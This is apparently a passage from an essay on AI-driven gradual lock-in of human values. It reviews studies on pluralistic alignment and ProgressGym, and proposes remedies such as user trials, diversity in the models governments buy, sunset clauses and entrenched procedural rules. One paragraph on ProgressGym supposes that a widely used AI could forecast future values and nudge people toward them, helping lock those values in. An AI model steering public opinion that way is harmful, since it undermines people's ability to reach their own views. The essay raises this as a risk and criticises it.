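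A fall in responsiveness could be harmless if people had already heard and answered the arguments. The test also can't include arguments nobody has thought of, which would matter most if AI had narrowed what people think about.

For institutions, researchers could count how often legislatures amend rules and how often people appeal successfully. Both counts can be misleading. The Americans Tocqueville described amended their laws constantly but left the basic ones alone, while the US Supreme Court reversed its reading of "equal protection" without any amendment. Few successful appeals could mean that the decisions are good, that claimants have given up, or that the appeal body uses the same AI model as the original office. Separately recording the appeals that led an agency to change its rule would help, since most successful appeals probably correct only one decision.

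People can easily overestimate how many independent models their society relies on. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans to study 60 contested questions and grouped them by which of one another's statements they agreed with. Participants also rated how well eight models' answers represented their own views. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

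On average, each model covered 39 per cent of the viewpoints. If the models had missed viewpoints independently, the eight together would have covered about 98 per cent. They covered 69 per cent, which is what two or three independent models would achieve. Some of the shortfall may come from viewpoints that hardly any short answer could satisfy. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Still, a government that bought from eight companies should not assume it had eight separate sources of judgement. A count of models also would not show how heavily people relied on them.

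### Models that represent several viewpoints

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers train models to reflect the variety of human values instead of an average preference. It describes three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerable* model takes on whatever perspective the user specifies. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

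Only Overton pluralism clearly works against gradual lock-in. A steerable model will give answers that match the user's views every time. A distributional model gives most users the majority's answer. If people then adopt the answer they hear, opinion follows the Pólya urn rule, and each view's early share settles into a permanent one.

Ordinary alignment training may reduce the variety in models' answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's answers, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it, and the distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. In reply, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes such apparent losses mostly to models dropping unhelpful answers and combining several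 good ones into one longer response. That is a reasonable explanation for the open-ended questions it examined, but it doesn't explain the survey results, because a model can't combine answers when it has to pick one option.

Developers can train models to cover more viewpoints. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching more of the viewpoints on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. One three-billion-parameter model's average coverage score rose from about 17 to 47 out of 100. However, an AI system generated the reference viewpoints and people only reviewed them, so a model would earn no reward for expressing a view that both the system and the reviewers had missed.

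A general problem with using Overton pluralism against lock-in is that it can exclude views few people hold yet. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. In 1800, votes for women would have failed the second test almost everywhere. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton window moves over time, so developers would have to keep measuring it, and surveys tend to miss new ideas. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 60 people answered each question. If one person in a hundred holds a view, a sample of 60 has a 55 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. Even if the sample included one such person, they would be unlikely to be counted as a separate group.

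*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works in and around this field, sorting them by what a model should do with disagreement and whose opinions it should reflect. Neither question covers how a model should treat opinions that hardly anyone holds yet. Developers could partly address this by having models include a few rare but well-argued positions, labelled as rare. But Sorensen and colleagues warn about false balance, and someone would have to decide which rare positions to include.

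Users seem fairly willing to accept balanced answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. Approval was less than 10 per cent lower for answers with one short paragraph for each side than for answers that took the reader's side. This is encouraging, given how much people like agreeable chatbots. But participants rated single answers rather than choosing an assistant to use for a year. The balanced answers also covered only the existing two sides of each issue, so they would do little for someone who thought both sides were asking the wrong question.

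Hearing the other side can also make opinions a little less fixed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), dialogues where the AI presented opposing views reduced polarisation of opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation more than dialogues where users had to argue against their own side. This reduction may not last, because the experiment measured it right after the dialogues and most persuasion effects fade.

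### Training that anticipates moral change

A model that represents today's opinions, however fairly, will become outdated if those opinions change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore suggested that AI systems should learn how moral views have changed in the past and use this to anticipate how they will change next. They collected text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of that time.

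They then set three tasks for other AI systems. In the first, a system had to keep up with the stand-ins' changing values. In the second, it had to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, which imitated the feedback loop, the system and the stand-ins learned from each other, and the score depended on how close the stand-ins came to the values of later centuries.

Some systems, the followers, retrained on each century's preferences, while others extended recent trends and trained on the result. In the feedback-loop task, the most sophisticated trend-extending system scored 39.0 and the corresponding follower 36.7. With a different training method, the follower scored 38.6, and the trend-extending systems broke down before the researchers could score them. The simplest form of trend extension did worse than following. The researchers describe these results as exploratory and far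 from conclusive.

The stand-ins are a weak point because Qiu, Zhang and colleagues made them by further training a modern model, Llama 3, so even the thirteenth-century version had already been trained on internet text. They concede that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent, and that the texts, nearly all of which are in English, have little cultural variety.

The aim is also a problem, because the score counts whatever later centuries believed as progress. A system would earn points for predicting a moral decline. If a widely used AI system forecast the next century's values and nudged people towards them, the nudging could make the forecast come true and help lock those values in. It would be safer to use such a system to warn people about possible blind spots and leave them to make up their own minds.

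### Trials on users

Developers could test the feedback loop with a randomised trial. They could give one group of users a model retrained on recent conversations and another group a model retrained without them, then compare the groups' opinions and responses to new evidence a year later. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-point difference, and about a million in each to detect a difference of a tenth of a point. Few academic teams could recruit a million people, but the largest AI companies already have enough users.

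Such a trial would miss effects that spread from person to person. If users in the first group talked to users in the second, the two groups would become more alike and the difference between them would look too small. Randomising whole towns or countries would reduce this problem but would leave far fewer units to compare. A one-year trial also can't show whether an effect will last a century.

Experiments on people's values also need their consent. In 2014, Facebook faced heavy criticism after researchers published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users without telling them. An AI company that ran secret trials on moral opinions would learn how to shift those opinions, which might be more useful to it than learning how to keep them open. So outside researchers should probably design the trials and publish the results, whatever they are.

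### Variety among the models that public bodies use

A government could forbid any single developer from supplying more than, for example, a third of its offices. Offices wouldn't arrange this themselves, because each would usually prefer the model that looked most accurate. But if offices used different models, claimants in different towns could be treated differently. To avoid this, a single model could make the first decision everywhere, and a different model could check a random sample of files. An official would decide when the two disagreed. If the second model checked 50,000 files a year and disagreed on 3 per cent, officials would see 1,500 cases in which the right reading of a rule was in doubt. New readings are most likely to begin in such cases.

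This works only if the second model is different. The results from Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that choosing a model from another company isn't enough, so the government might need to pay for one trained on different data or on ratings from different people.

On the other hand, Stray and colleagues think one AI source that everyone trusts is better than rival sources that hostile groups trust separately, because people who share no source of information may be unable to settle anything. But they also want several widely trusted models. A government could try to buy models that differ in their judgements but that most citizens accept, though it may be hard to find many.

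### Rules that expire

An expiry rule, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Normally a law stays in force, even if nobody thinks about it, until people who want change build a majority. An expiry date requires the law's supporters to build a majority to keep it. This addresses one of the main worries about AI in institutions, that nobody would attempt a reform even if it were easy.

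Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not bind the living. James Madison replied that this would make property insecure and deprive governments of the respect that comes with age.

The effect of requiring a law to be renewed depends on whether legislators take renewal seriously. A law that comes up for renewal every ten years has a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century if each vote has a 10 per cent chance of ending it. If renewal has become a formality and that chance is 1 per cent, the law has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Since 1689, Parliament in London has periodically had to renew the law on military discipline, originally so that no king could keep an army without its consent, but it has hardly ever refused.

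AI could make renewal more of a formality, especially if the system that applies a rule also writes the report on how well the rule is working. A stricter renewal process would require officials to decide a random sample of cases without AI before each vote and to publish how often their decisions differed from the system's. The same requirement could apply to the tests agencies use to approve new models, since an old test can preserve old values.

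Expiry dates can also remove laws that people want. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because Congress failed to renew it, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it.

### A period of reflection

MacAskill wants society to think before it makes irreversible choices, such as deciding who may claim other star systems. Forethought published his essay on "viatopia", his name for a society that is heading towards the best future open to it, or one nearly as good. People can aim for viatopia without first agreeing on where they want to end up. His series on improving the long-run future, *Better Futures*, also discusses collective decision-making and AI that helps people deliberate.

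He thinks society could get there in small steps, using the logic of lock-in escape velocity for a good end. The country that led in AI might call a constitutional convention with delegates from every country and give it a month. If that was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for one year and meet again. At each stage, people would need only enough wisdom to see that they needed a little more time. Agreeing to a month is much easier than agreeing to a century, although opponents might refuse the month because they could foresee the extensions that would follow.

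The proposed convention to postpone decisions about star systems suits deliberate lock-in better than gradual lock-in, where nobody makes a decision that could be postponed. To detect gradual lock-in, people would have to meet on fixed dates, whether or not anything seemed urgent, and ask which of their opinions they had stopped examining. They would also have to do some of this without the AI systems that might have influenced them, or at least compare groups that had used different systems. Nobody has tried anything like this on a global scale. Deliberative Polls show that ordinary people can discuss hard questions and change their minds, but the polls usually last a few days and their results aren't binding.

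### Fixing some rules in order to stay open

Many of these remedies need rules that stay in place. An expiry date is useless if a government can cancel it at will, and so is a period of reflection if the most powerful country can end it early. Somebody therefore has to write rules that keep values open to change and protect those rules from later majorities, which is itself a deliberate choice about the long-run future.

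In March 1933 the German Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament. The vote met the constitution's two-thirds requirement, although the government had already arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. In response, Germany's 1949 constitution put human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment.

The argument for a thin procedural commitment is that it settles how people may change their values without settling what they should value. It might guarantee free speech, regular elections and the right to leave, and forbid anyone to hold power permanently. People who disagree about religion or inequality can all accept this, because any of them might one day be in the minority. It may also preserve more possible futures than it removes, by making permanent dictatorship less likely. If an unprotected society had a 5 per cent chance each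 century of falling under a permanent dictatorship, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years.

The objection is that procedures contain values too. Free debate and the right to leave suit people who prize individual choice, but a community that considers some truths too sacred to debate may not survive under them. Any voting rule must also settle whether children, future generations, animals and perhaps AI systems count, which is a moral question. Even the US Constitution's article on amendments, a largely procedural text, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the slave trade, and it still protects each state's equal vote in the Senate.

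The critics seem right that even thin rules would be a form of lock-in if they lasted long enough. Drafters can reduce the problem by making the rules difficult but not impossible to change, for example by requiring two large majorities twenty years apart. This may be the best compromise available for the next few centuries, but it becomes less stable over longer periods. If each 25-year generation had a 2 per cent chance of abolishing the safeguards for good, they would last about 1,250 years on average and would almost certainly be gone within 10,000. To keep values open for a million years, people would need either safeguards that nobody could remove, which would mean returning to the AI-enforced constitution, or a reliable way to restore them if they were lost.

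### The cost of openness

A society that can correct its mistakes can also abandon values that were right. Suppose that each century it has a 20 per cent chance of correcting a mistaken value and a 5 per cent chance of losing a right one. In the long run, it would hold the right value 80 per cent of the time. Fixing its present value permanently would do better only if that value were more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

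The case for keeping values open rather than fixing them depends on people changing their minds for good reasons. In the kind of drift that Hanson fears, an open society might have the same 5 per cent chance of abandoning a right value as of abandoning a wrong one. It would then hold the right value only half of the time, and would do better to fix any value that was more likely right than wrong. Openness is therefore worth much less without the habits and institutions that help good arguments persuade people.

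A society would also have to estimate its own chance of being right, and people tend to overestimate it. Most Europeans in 1700 would have been well over 80 per cent confident that hereditary rank was right.
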